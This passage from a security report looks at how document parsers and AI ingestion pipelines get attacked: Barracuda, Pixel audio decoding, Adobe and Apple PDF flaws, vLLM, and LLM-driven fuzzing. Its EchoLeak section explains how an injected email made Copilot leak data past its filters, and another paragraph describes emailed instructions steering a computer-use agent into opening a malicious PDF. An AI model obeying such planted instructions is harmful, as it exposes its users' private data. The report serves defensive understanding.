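The flaw has two CVE numbers, CVE-2023-7101 for the library and CVE-2023-7102 for Barracuda's use of it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-7101* lists a severity score based on a local attack that requires user interaction. The attack on Barracuda's gateway required no user interaction, and CVE-2023-7102 scored 9.8. CISA added the library flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 January 2024.

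The same group had already attacked Barracuda gateways through a different flaw, CVE-2023-2868, starting in October 2022. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), a Mandiant report, describes that campaign. The attackers sent TAR archives. As in Unstructured, the developers had trusted names that the sender chose. When the gateway unpacked an archive, it inserted the names of the files inside into a system command without checking them, so the attackers could put their own commands in a file name.

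This earlier campaign was much larger. Barracuda believed that the attackers had compromised 5% of active gateways, and it advised affected customers to replace the machines. Almost a third of the affected organizations were government agencies. The attackers searched for particular data to steal, and in some cases moved from the gateway into the rest of the victim's network.

Many of the emails in that campaign looked like clumsy spam, with poor grammar and even unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers probably did this on purpose, so that spam filters would catch the messages or security staff would not bother to investigate them. The attackers only needed the gateway to scan the email, so they did not have to convince anyone to open an attachment. An unread email was also less likely to give them away.

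Some of the archives also had names ending in .jpg or .dat, but the gateway still unpacked them. A rule that blocked attachments by file extension would have missed them.

Barracuda's gateway parsed strangers' files automatically, as an AI pipeline does, though it was not an AI system. If a company has both a gateway and an AI pipeline, the same spreadsheet may go through two sets of parsers before anyone sees it. A scanner in front of the pipeline may catch known malware, but it is also one more program that an attacker can target with a malicious file.

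### Phones that decode audio on arrival

Virus scanners have to open attachments before the user does. According to Project Zero, AI features now give messaging apps a reason to do the same, because efficient analysis often requires the phone to decode media before the user opens the message.

On the Pixel 9, two processes decoded incoming audio. One produced transcripts for Google Messages, and the other seemed to make messages searchable, although Project Zero was not certain of its purpose. Both used every audio decoder on the phone, including one from Dolby for formats common in films and television. Android phones have no software for recording in those formats, so genuine messages would almost never use them. Using the Dolby decoder on incoming messages therefore had little benefit for users, but it let attackers reach a memory corruption flaw in the decoder by sending a message.

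Project Zero prepared for about three weeks, found this flaw in less than two days, and spent eight person-weeks turning it into a working exploit. The team spent another three weeks on a second flaw, in a driver, that gave an attacker control of the phone's operating system. The first exploit worked only about once in sixteen attempts, but the decoder restarted roughly three seconds after each crash, so an attacker could keep sending messages until one worked. An ingestion pipeline that automatically restarts a crashed parser can also let an attacker keep trying.

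The phone makers were slow to fix the Dolby flaw. Project Zero reported it to Dolby in June 2025 and published it on 15 October. Samsung released the first fix for any Android phone on 12 November. Google did not fix it on Pixel phones until 5 January 2026, 82 days after publication. Publishing a flaw before a fix is available pressures companies to act but leaves users with little they can do. Unstructured's users could have upgraded as soon as they heard about its flaw, so there was less reason to delay telling them.

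The delay came partly from disagreement about how serious the flaw was. Android rated it only "moderate" because the decoder ran in a process with limited permissions, while Samsung rated it "critical". Dolby's advisory described the flaw as a risk mainly when combined with others. Project Zero objected that most modern attacks combine several flaws, and that this one already let an attacker run code in the decoder. Project Zero also argued that suppliers like Dolby expect the phone's defences to limit the damage, while Android relies too much on its suppliers' code being free of bugs. Android has since changed its rules to rate similar flaws as critical.

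A later exploit against the Pixel 10 began with the same Dolby flaw but used a different driver flaw for the second stage, according to VPNCentral's *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for Pixel 10 devices*. Google has fixed both flaws. Project Zero has not managed to exploit the Dolby flaw on iPhones or Macs, because Apple's version of the decoder has an extra check that stops it from writing outside its memory.

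To reduce the risk, Project Zero recommends removing rarely used decoders from automatic processing, which would also make sense for email pipelines. A company that indexes invoices may need to open PDFs and spreadsheets, but probably not every format its extraction library supports. It can leave files in other formats unopened until someone asks for them.

### EchoLeak needed only text

A pipeline with perfect parsers would still pass the text of an email to a language model. The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) showed that this could be enough to steal data. Researchers at the security company Aim found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can answer questions using an employee's emails and files.

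An attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for the model. The employee doesn't have to open it. When they later ask Copilot a question, the retrieval system selects the email as relevant and adds it to the prompt. The model follows the instructions, finds sensitive information elsewhere in its context, and includes it in a web address that points to the attacker's server. When a program requests that address, the server receives the information.

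Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a similar method that sends the data out when the user clicks a link. A chat window that loads images automatically can make the click unnecessary, because it requests each image's address as soon as it displays the answer. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that EchoLeak did not need a click.

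Microsoft had defences against this type of attack, including a classifier that tries to detect malicious instructions and a filter that removes links. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack combined several techniques to get past them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the email relied on particular syntax in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text. Aim calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which an attacker manipulates a model into revealing information from outside its intended context.

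A "zero-click" attack like EchoLeak still depends on someone asking Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the attacker's email. An attacker can make this more likely by sending a long email that the system will split into many chunks, or several emails on topics employees often ask about. Aim calls this "RAG spraying", according to techwormom.pages.dev. The email can sit in an index until someone asks such a question, whereas the attack on Unstructured can succeed as soon as the pipeline processes the attachment.

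Aim reported the flaw, which scored 9.3 for severity, in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for every customer at once without asking them to upgrade. It did not have to choose, as Unstructured did, between warning some users and protecting others. However, its fix took about four months, compared with nine days for Unstructured's.

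RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak maliciously, so the case shows only that researchers could steal data from a widely used product with one email. The evidence of real harm is stronger for attachment parsing, because of the Barracuda attacks.

Aim's researchers described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, while Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The two views are compatible because EchoLeak combined a familiar method with a way to avoid the click. Willison argues that any system is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to malicious text, and has a way to send data out. An assistant that searches email meets the first two conditions almost by definition, so the most practical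 defence is often to restrict the third, for example by not loading images from unfamiliar addresses. But EchoLeak got past Microsoft's link filter, so one such restriction may not be enough.

Upgrading Unstructured would not have stopped EchoLeak, and Microsoft's fix for Copilot does not protect a company with a vulnerable parser. An attacker could try both approaches in one email, with instructions for the model in the body and an attachment that targets the parser. Turning off attachment processing blocks the attack on the parser, but the body still reaches the model.

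## What does an unpatched PDF reader flaw mean for an AI pipeline?

A flaw in a PDF reader such as Adobe Acrobat Reader usually can't harm an AI pipeline directly, because a typical ingestion pipeline extracts text without running a reader. The flaw matters if the pipeline opens files in that reader, or if an employee uses it to open a document that the assistant cited. Some readers and pipelines also use the same code to decode fonts and images, so a flaw in that code can affect both.

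### Four months of attacks on Adobe Reader

EXPMON (2026), a service that opens suspicious files in real applications and monitors the results, received a PDF from an anonymous user on 26 March 2026. The file triggered an experimental check, and the service recommended manual analysis. Its founder, Haifei Li, examined the file in the week of 7 April and found that it exploited an unknown flaw in the latest version of Adobe Reader. On VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on each uploaded file, only 5 of 64 had flagged it.

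Haifei Li published the findings on 7 April, before Adobe had fixed the flaw. The next day another researcher, Greg Lesnewich, found a variant that had been on VirusTotal since 28 November 2025, so attackers had a working exploit for at least 130 days before the public heard about it. Adobe (2026) released a fix for Windows and macOS on 11 April and confirmed that attackers were using the flaw, now called CVE-2026-34621. Publishing early can help attackers, but these attackers already had the exploit, and users could protect themselves at once by turning off JavaScript or switching to another reader.

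The attacks seem to have had narrow targets. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)* reports that Giuseppe Massaro, a malware researcher, analysed both files and found that they displayed Russian-language documents about gas supply disruptions and emergency response. This suggests that the attackers were targeting Russian speakers in government, energy or infrastructure. Sophos' *Adobe Reader zero-day vulnerability in active exploitation* (2026) also concludes that the attacks were targeted. But one of the malicious files it lists is named Invoice540.pdf, which would look ordinary in any company's accounts mailbox.

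Acrobat lets a PDF run JavaScript, for example to calculate totals in a form. It normally reserves more powerful functions, such as reading files from the disk, for trusted code. CVE-2026-34621 let a script in a PDF bypass this restriction and use those functions.

The Stack's *Adobe Reader 0day abused in wild to deliver three-stage exploit chain* quotes a pseudonymous researcher, Gi7w0rm, who identified three weaknesses that the attackers combined. One built-in Acrobat function did not properly check its input. Two other functions did not properly enforce the boundary between trusted and untrusted code. The third weakness was prototype pollution, which Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* describes as a JavaScript flaw that lets attackers add or change an application's objects and properties. JavaScript objects inherit properties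 from a shared object called a prototype, so if a malicious script can change the prototype, trusted code may pick up the attacker's value and act on it with its own privileges.

Once the script had these privileges, it collected the computer's language settings, the versions of Reader and the operating system, and the PDF's location on the disk. It sent them to the attackers' server through a function that Acrobat provides for subscribing to news feeds. The server could reply with more JavaScript, which Reader would run. Collecting these details first, which security researchers call fingerprinting, lets the attackers save their more valuable exploits for the victims they want.

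Haifei Li never received this second stage. The attackers' server accepted the connection but sent nothing back, perhaps because it had blocked the researcher's address or because the test machine did not match their target. To test the first stage, Li changed the exploit to contact a different server. Reader ran a harmless script that this server returned, and in a second test Reader sent the server an image from a Windows system folder. The first stage could therefore steal files by itself, but only those that Reader's sandbox allowed it to open. Adobe later confirmed that the flaw could also let an attacker run arbitrary code, but nobody has published the code that the attackers would have sent.

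### Which program opens the file?

In January, Haifei Li wrote that discussing an exploit is meaningless without specifying the software it targets. A malicious Word document, for instance, may do nothing in LibreOffice. To tell whether the Adobe flaw affects an AI system, an operator therefore has to identify which programs open the PDF, from its arrival until someone reads it.

A text extractor such as pypdf or pdfminer.six is safe from this flaw because it has no JavaScript engine. The visible page in the attackers' files was an image, so an extractor would have found little or none of the text a person saw. Most of the script was stored, encoded, in a form field, and an extractor that outputs the contents of form fields could have passed it to the index as a long string of meaningless characters. The string would make retrieval slightly worse but would not run.

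But extractors have many flaws of their own. In early December 2026, Debian's package tracker listed 70 open security issues for pypdf in the stable release, including one that lets an image use up the machine's resources. An operator who correctly decides that a zero-day in Adobe Reader does not affect the pipeline may still have a more urgent update to install.

The flaw does affect a Windows server that runs Acrobat itself, if JavaScript is on. A company might use such a server to convert PDFs into Word documents, or to process forms that other programs display badly. An attacker could steal whatever Acrobat can read from the account it runs under, which might include other customers' documents waiting for conversion. A Linux server does not have this problem, since the affected versions of Acrobat are for Windows and macOS.

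Adobe first scored the flaw's severity at 9.6, then lowered it to 8.6. SecurityWeek's *Adobe Patches Reader Zero-Day Exploited for Months* (2026) explains that the victim has to open the file locally. As with the flaw in Tika, the higher score suits an automatic pipeline better. Haifei Li warned that the new score did not make the update less urgent.

Some AI agents use a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. If such an agent double-clicks a PDF on a desktop where Acrobat is the default reader, the exploit runs as it would for a person. If the desktop opens PDFs in a browser's built-in viewer, this exploit fails. An attacker might still get the agent to use Acrobat by including instructions to do so in the email that delivers the PDF. Operators often create these desktops from a saved image, so they also have to update Acrobat in the image, or each new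 desktop will start with the old version.

Even a pipeline that never runs Acrobat can pass the exploit on to someone who does, because many assistants link to the original files they cite. Suppose a malicious invoice arrives in December 2025. The extractor handles it safely and the index stores its text. In March, an employee asks about the supplier, clicks the citation, and opens the original in an unpatched copy of Acrobat. The exploit then runs on the employee's computer, with access to files that the pipeline may never have held.

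This is probably the most common way for a reader flaw to affect a company with an AI assistant, because it requires only an ordinary extractor and an ordinary employee. The usual advice doesn't prevent it. Sophos recommends training people to be wary of unsolicited attachments, but this file seems to come from the company's own assistant. Companies also encourage employees to check an assistant's sources, which is sensible but in this case leads them to open the file.

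Some assistants instead display the original PDF in the browser. Many websites do this with PDF.js, a Mozilla viewer that is also part of Firefox. It contains none of Adobe's code, so CVE-2026-34621 does not affect it. But PDF.js had a serious flaw of its own, CVE-2024-4367, which Mozilla fixed in May 2024. The viewer did not check the type of a value in a PDF's font data, so a malicious PDF could run JavaScript in the viewer. On a website with its own copy of PDF.js, that script could run with the site's permissions. In an AI assistant's web interface, it might have read the user's conversations or sent requests in the user's name. A website that still uses a version older than 4.2.67 remains vulnerable, even if its visitors update their browsers.

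### When a file overwrites memory

Most of the dangerous flaws in PDF readers involve memory corruption, although CVE-2026-34621 did not. In a bulletin of 8 September 2026, Adobe (2026) listed 32 flaws in Acrobat and Reader. Eighteen of them could let an attacker run code, and all eighteen are memory errors.

A program written in C or C++ has to reserve memory before it stores data there. To open an image, it might multiply the width by the height to work out how much memory it needs. Computers store many numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a result that is too large can wrap around to a small one, which is called an integer overflow. The program then reserves too little memory for the image and, when it writes the whole image there, overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

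Usually the program just crashes. But an attacker who controls both what the program writes and what it overwrites may be able to make it run code of their choice. They do this by replacing one of the addresses in memory that determine which instructions the program runs next. Modern systems make this difficult, for example by placing code and data at random addresses, so turning a file that causes a crash into a working attack often takes much more work.

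CVE-2026-81983, one of the flaws in Adobe's September bulletin, is a typical case. Intruder's *CVE-2026-81983* (2026) quotes social media posts from October that describe an integer overflow in Acrobat's image processing. A 745-byte PDF can trigger the overflow. Researchers at the security company Remedio found the flaw, and Adobe knew of no attacks when it released the fix. Acrobat decodes images whether or not JavaScript is on, so turning JavaScript off would not have removed this flaw.

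On 28 September 2026, Apple fixed CVE-2026-86950, a memory flaw in CoreGraphics, the component that draws images and PDFs on iPhones and Macs. The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that someone may have exploited the flaw in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific people with versions of iOS before iOS 27. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities a day after the fix and gave federal agencies until 2 October to install it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026). Apple did not extend the fix to some older iPhones and iPads until 26 October.

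The security firm Calif worked out the cause by comparing versions of iOS from before and after the fix. The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026) describes how an attack would work:

1. The attacker puts a font with enormous coordinates in a PDF.
2. CoreGraphics converts the coordinates to a format that cannot hold such large numbers. One of its functions uses the largest number available, while another cuts off the excess and gets a different result.
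3. Because of this mismatch, CoreGraphics calculates too narrow a box for the letter and reserves too little memory.
4. It draws the letter and writes outside that memory.

Calif published a PDF that crashes unpatched iPhones and Macs in this way but does not run any code. The file gives an attacker some control over a small write to memory. Turning that into a full attack would take further work, and Calif did not have the file from the real attacks and does not know how those attackers did it. The evidence is stronger for the Mac crash than for the iPhone crash, because Calif published a detailed record only of the Mac crash.

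Calif has also demonstrated complete attacks on iPhones, but there is no public evidence that they used this flaw. *iPhone* (Calif, 2026), posted on 16 October, shows videos of attacks through Signal and iMessage but does not name any flaw or explain how the attacks worked. On 3 November Calif showed another attack, using a malicious PDF sent by AirDrop to an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for high-risk users such as journalists and politicians. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that this attack survived a later update to iOS 27.2. The phone was therefore probably running an earlier version of iOS 27, which Apple does not list as affected by CVE-2026-86950. If so, Calif used a different flaw.

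It is also unclear how the original attackers delivered their PDF. Apple credited Meta's security team with finding the flaw, so Calif looked at recent changes to WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The new version checks PDFs for suspicious fonts and doesn't automatically parse any it flags. This suggests that the attackers may have used WhatsApp, but Calif calls the evidence circumstantial and did not test the idea. Calif suggested in an early version of its analysis that WhatsApp could deliver such a PDF when the victim opened a chat, but left this out of a later version.

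Comparing the severity scores of the two memory flaws directly is misleading. Apple's flaw scores 8.8 and Adobe's 7.8 only because Apple's is scored as a network attack and Adobe's as a local one. Both scores assume that the victim takes some action, but Calif's test program used the same function that apps use to make thumbnails of attachments, and an app could make a thumbnail before anyone opens the file.

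The table applies all three flaws to some common ways of opening a PDF, assuming that nobody has installed the fixes.

| Program that opens the PDF | Acrobat's JavaScript (CVE-2026-34621) | Acrobat's image handling (CVE-2026-81983) | Apple's CoreGraphics (CVE-2026-86950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypdf or pdfminer.six on Linux | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PDF.js in a browser on Windows | Safe | Safe | Safe |
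| Acrobat on Windows, JavaScript on | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Acrobat on Windows, JavaScript off | Safe | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Apple's Preview on a Mac | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable |

A malicious PDF can exploit an unpatched reader flaw whether a server, an agent or a person opens the file, although a person might notice something odd and decide not to open it.

### Engines and decoders that several programs share

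Seemingly unrelated PDF readers and text extractors can contain the same code. For example, PDFium is the engine that displays PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, and Python programs can use it through the pypdfium2 package to extract text and draw pages. PyMuPDF, another popular Python package, does the same with MuPDF, an engine also used in a desktop reader. A flaw in either engine may affect both people who read PDFs and pipelines that process them.

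The engines in turn rely on smaller shared libraries. FreeType, which reads fonts, is part of PDFium, MuPDF and many other programs. Other libraries decode image formats such as JPEG and JPEG 2000. A notice about a flaw in one of these libraries may not mention PDFs, even though a PDF can contain the font or image that triggers the flaw.

An operator still has to check whether the pipeline runs the vulnerable part of the engine. According to pypdfium2's documentation, developers have to request a special build to get JavaScript and XFA forms. With the standard build, a flaw in PDFium's JavaScript support would affect Chrome but not the pipeline. The task matters too. Apple's flaw was in code that draws letters, and a program that only extracts text may never draw any. A similar flaw in PDFium might not affect a pipeline that extracts text but might affect one that turns pages into images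 for OCR.

The pypdfium2 package normally includes its own copy of PDFium, so updating Chrome on the same machine does not update that copy. The operator has to wait for a new version of the package and then install it. If a flaw becomes public when Chrome fixes it, attackers can study the fix while pipelines still run the old version of PDFium.

This can happen in AI software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to run language models on their own servers. If the server was running a model that accepts video, an attacker could take it over by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack relied on two separate weaknesses.

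The first was in an error message. If someone sent vLLM an invalid image, its image library produced an error that included an address in the server's memory, and vLLM returned that error to the sender. Randomizing memory addresses protects a program only if attackers can't find them out. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that the leak reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

The second weakness came from third-party code. vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, an image-processing library. OX Security found that OpenCV included a copy of FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video decoders, with a memory flaw in its JPEG 2000 decoder. An attacker could make a video out of JPEG 2000 images, send it to the server, and use the leaked address to turn the memory error into code execution. A default installation of vLLM does not require a password or key, so anyone who could reach the server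 could attempt this attack.

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw, which affected versions from 0.8.3 onwards. The case involves video and does not show that a PDF could have done the same. But a company running a language model might not have known that its server contained FFmpeg, and could easily have ignored a notice about a flaw in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder.

### What an operator can do before a fix exists

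Attackers could exploit the flaw for more than four months before Adobe's users received a public warning, and the fix came four days after that. A company that reacted perfectly to the warning would have protected itself for only those four days, so measures practical enough to leave in place permanently are more useful.

Turning off JavaScript in Acrobat is one of these, and The Stack recommends it as a simple first step. Some forms will stop calculating totals or checking entries, which may annoy employees who fill them in. Servers that only convert documents and agents that only read them seldom need these features. There is also good reason to leave JavaScript off after an update. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU126064 Prototype pollution in Adobe Acrobat and Adobe Reader* (2026) listed another flaw of the same type, CVE-2026-34626, three days after Adobe's emergency fix. Adobe's September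 bulletin included another, CVE-2026-81994, which could let an attacker read files.

Sophos suggested that people temporarily stop using Adobe Reader to open PDFs. This works against a known attack, because the attackers' file depends on Acrobat. Switching readers is less useful as a permanent measure, since *Processing Dangerous Paths* found flaws in most other readers too. Haifei Li notes that attackers have used zero-days in WPS Office, a rival office suite that also opens PDFs. A Mac user who moved from Acrobat to Preview in April would have avoided Adobe's flaw but relied on CoreGraphics, which had a flaw that Apple did not fix until September.

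A pipeline can also hold suspicious files until a fix is available. If the flaw is only in a reader, the operator can keep extracting and indexing new PDFs while blocking downloads of the originals. Employees can then still ask questions about a document but can't open it in Acrobat. If the flaw is in the extractor's own engine, the operator has to hold the files before extraction.

Deciding which files to hold is harder. Sophos recommends scanning PDF attachments and blocking suspicious ones, but few antivirus programs recognised this exploit before Haifei Li's post. A simpler rule is to hold any PDF that contains JavaScript, since an invoice rarely needs it. This will also hold some harmless forms, and an attacker can try to hide the script from a simple scanner. The rule also misses files that attack an image or font decoder without any script. WhatsApp's check for malformed fonts catches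 some of these, but a program that checks fonts has to parse them, so it can have flaws too.

For cited sources, the safest option is often to draw each page as an image, build a new PDF from the images, and link to this copy instead of the original. The copy contains none of the original's scripts, fonts or compressed image data. Employees can't select text, follow links or fill in forms in the copy, and any digital signature is lost, so some people will still need the original. The converter also has to open the untrusted file, so it should run in a sandbox and should not use the engine with the flaw. Before September, for example, converting PDFs with CoreGraphics could have triggered Apple's flaw on the machine doing the conversion.

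Operators who can't stop using Acrobat can at least watch its network traffic. Haifei Li recommends looking for web requests with "Adobe Synchronizer" in the User-Agent field. This is more reliable than blocking the attackers' known addresses, because the two samples used different servers. Massaro suggests monitoring for the Acrobat component that made the connections. A server that only converts files rarely needs to contact the internet, so its operator can usually block all outgoing connections. That would have stopped this exploit from sending the data it collected directly to the attackers or receiving a second stage.

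A company that keeps its original files can check them once researchers have identified an attack. Sophos published digital fingerprints of two malicious PDFs, and the company can compare them with every file its pipeline has stored since November. A match would show that an exploit had arrived, and access records might show who opened it. Finding no match is less conclusive, because attackers can change a file's fingerprint by altering a single byte.

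Installing the fix does not undo an attack that has already succeeded. An update in April does not recover files stolen in January, and an attacker who ran code may have installed something that remains, as Calif's Lockdown Mode attack did on an iPhone. If a server opened one of the known files in a vulnerable version of Acrobat, its operator should replace any passwords and keys the server held and rebuild it from a clean copy.

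## How fast are parser flaws found, and can operators tell which ones they have?

AI systems now find flaws in document software much faster than developers fix them. Each fix helps only the operators who install it. Many operators don't know which parsers their pipelines contain, so they can't tell which fixes they need.

### Turning a manual into tests

Researchers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated files and watching for crashes. Random files rarely test a PDF reader's JavaScript engine deeply, because a useful test has to call the right functions in a sensible order with suitable values. Adobe's manual for these functions is more than 700 pages long, and some earlier fuzzing tools relied on experts to convert it into rules by hand.

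Guo, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities*, describe PDFuzzer, which gives much of this work to a language model:

1. A program extracts each function's description from the manual. For 231 functions that the manual omits, the model infers what they do from their names, inputs and related functions.
2. The model writes rules for generating valid values for each input. One function has 23 inputs, so the model handles them one at a time to avoid losing details.
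3. The model looks for functions that affect each other. For example, a script must create a form field before fetching it, and must use the same name both times.
4. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, fills in the details. PDFuzzer puts the resulting scripts into PDFs and deliberately corrupts about 15% of them.

A flaw in Foxit PDF Reader shows why the links between functions matter. If a script creates a pop-up menu and then searches the document for the menu's name, the search releases memory that Foxit still needs, and using a menu again can crash the program. A tool that picks names at random would almost never trigger the flaw, because it would have to pick the same name for both the menu and the search.

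The team ran PDFuzzer for two weeks on what were then the latest versions of Foxit, Adobe Acrobat Reader and PDF-XChange Editor. It found 31 previously unknown flaws. The seven rival set-ups each found at most 6, all of which PDFuzzer also found. Simply asking a language model to write the tests found one flaw. A version of PDFuzzer that ignored links between functions found 7.

The researchers rated 11 of the flaws as potentially allowing code execution. Vendors had confirmed or fixed 26 of the 31, and 10 had CVE numbers. The paper says in one place that vendors had fixed all 26, but its list shows one as only confirmed.

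A full run cost $61 to $92 in model fees. The three models the team tried date from 2024 and early 2025, and switching between them barely changed how much of Acrobat's code the tests reached. An attacker could therefore afford the same approach and use an older model.

The flaws are in JavaScript engines, which extractors such as pypdf don't have, but the method could work on other well-documented software. The team also generated test rules for 2,925 functions in Microsoft Word's macro language, though it has not reported using them to test Word.

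### Thousands of reports, few fixes

The largest public record of AI-discovered flaws comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that a person had validated each one. SC Media reported that Claude had no custom tools for the task. One flaw was in Ghostscript, which many programs use to process PDF and PostScript files.

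By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws and reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real, including duplicates and bugs that developers may choose not to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

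Many of the published flaws are in software that processes documents and media. Twelve are in LibreOffice, which Unstructured uses to open old .doc files. All twelve are rated medium severity, and two are in code that handles PDFs. Others affect the image libraries ImageMagick and libvips, the XML parser libexpat, and junrar, which unpacks RAR archives. ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, had three high-severity flaws in code that unpacks files.

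Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's public ledger partly answers the second complaint. It lists a code computed from each report, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has changed the text, but does not show that the flaw is real.

The totals also need some caution. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws in the ledger that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates. The evidence is strongest where the software's own developers judged the reports. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

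### Slow fixes favour attackers

Anthropic knows of patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that checking and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them, and that some developers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes the many that were still unpatched.

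A fix also doesn't protect most users until it is released. On 20 February, about two weeks after Anthropic announced the Ghostscript flaw, someone pointed out on Openwall's security mailing list that no release contained the fix. The latest release dated from September 2025. The developers had added the fix to the public source code, so attackers could study it before most users could install it.

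AI makes delays in patching more dangerous. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in less than an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the median wait between a public fix and the Firefox release containing it was 19 days. The model also turned 8 of 21 Windows patches into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

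The Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, not the complete browser, and a real attacker would also have to find victims and deliver the exploit. The experiment did not cover document parsers. But many parsers are open source, so attackers can compare versions in the same way. A Python library on a server also usually doesn't update itself as Firefox does.

Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long term but says attackers could gain in the short term. Its forecasts call for some caution because it sells AI security tools, but the gap between reports and patches supports the short-term warning. Searching less for flaws would not solve the problem, because attackers can run similar searches. For now, AI discovery mostly helps operators who install fixes within days, while those who take months face more attacks on known flaws.

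### Familiar mistakes in AI software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines whether software built around language models contains new kinds of coding mistake. The researchers searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "embeddings", and found 295 advisories covering 133 packages.

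Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by unsafe deserialization and general command injection, with 22 each. Operating-system command injection, counted separately, had 19 cases, as did cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in visitors' browsers. Path traversal had 18. The researchers found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the team collected them.

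This suggests that ordinary security reviews and testing tools can find many of the flaws in AI software. But the method was unlikely to reveal a new kind of weakness, because advisories label flaws from a standard list and an unfamiliar flaw may get the nearest existing label. The search also missed advisories that don't mention language models, which could include flaws in general PDF libraries. It covered only reported flaws, so it provides little evidence about split-view documents, which don't require a coding mistake.

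The researchers also classified 100 of the advisories by how the flaw exposes an AI system. The most common category, with 44 advisories, was supply chain risk, which comes from components, models or data that someone else supplied. They found that GitHub's advisories have no field to show whether a package is related to language models, so operators can't filter for flaws in AI software and have to know which packages their pipelines use.

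### Parsers inside other packages

Installing a LangChain loader may also install transitive dependencies, which are packages that other packages need. For example, the developer may get Unstructured, which uses pdfminer.six to read PDFs. The developer's code may mention only LangChain, so a warning about pdfminer.six can seem irrelevant.

Loaders with different names can also use the same parser. LangChain offers separate loaders for PDFMiner and PDFPlumber, but Liu and Ming left PDFPlumber out of one comparison because it is a wrapper around a PDFMiner library. A company that switched from PDFMiner to PDFPlumber to avoid a flaw could still be running the vulnerable code.

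Some parsers are separate programs that don't appear in a list of Python packages. ImageMagick, for example, normally uses Ghostscript to open PDFs. A developer who installs ImageMagick to resize images may not realize that the server can now process PostScript.

Identifying the parser is even harder with hosted services, because customers can't inspect the vendor's machines. Even a brand name or a visible log can mislead them. Liu and Ming found that Adobe's desktop and cloud products extracted some test PDFs differently. In one case, the chat assistant Kimi showed a work log that mentioned PyPDF2, but its answer did not match what that library extracts.

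### Identifying a parser from its output

Differences between parsers can also help identify them. In parser fingerprinting, a tester submits a small, unusual PDF, which can be harmless, and compares the extracted text with the known output of various parsers.

Liu and Ming made a four-page test PDF. One page has a font whose letter table doesn't match the shapes on the page, one has three columns stored in an unusual order, and two have fonts with missing information. Parsers handle these problems differently, and the combined results distinguished all 16 PDF processing stacks the researchers tested.

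They also found two one-page PDFs that together could distinguish seven LangChain loaders. The first shows "LARK-27", followed by the characters "XQ9" scaled to zero height, which makes them invisible. The second shows "ABC" in a font that has glyph names but no table mapping glyphs to letters.

| LangChain loader | Text from the first PDF | Text from the second PDF |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | Names of the shapes |
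| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | Names of the shapes |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

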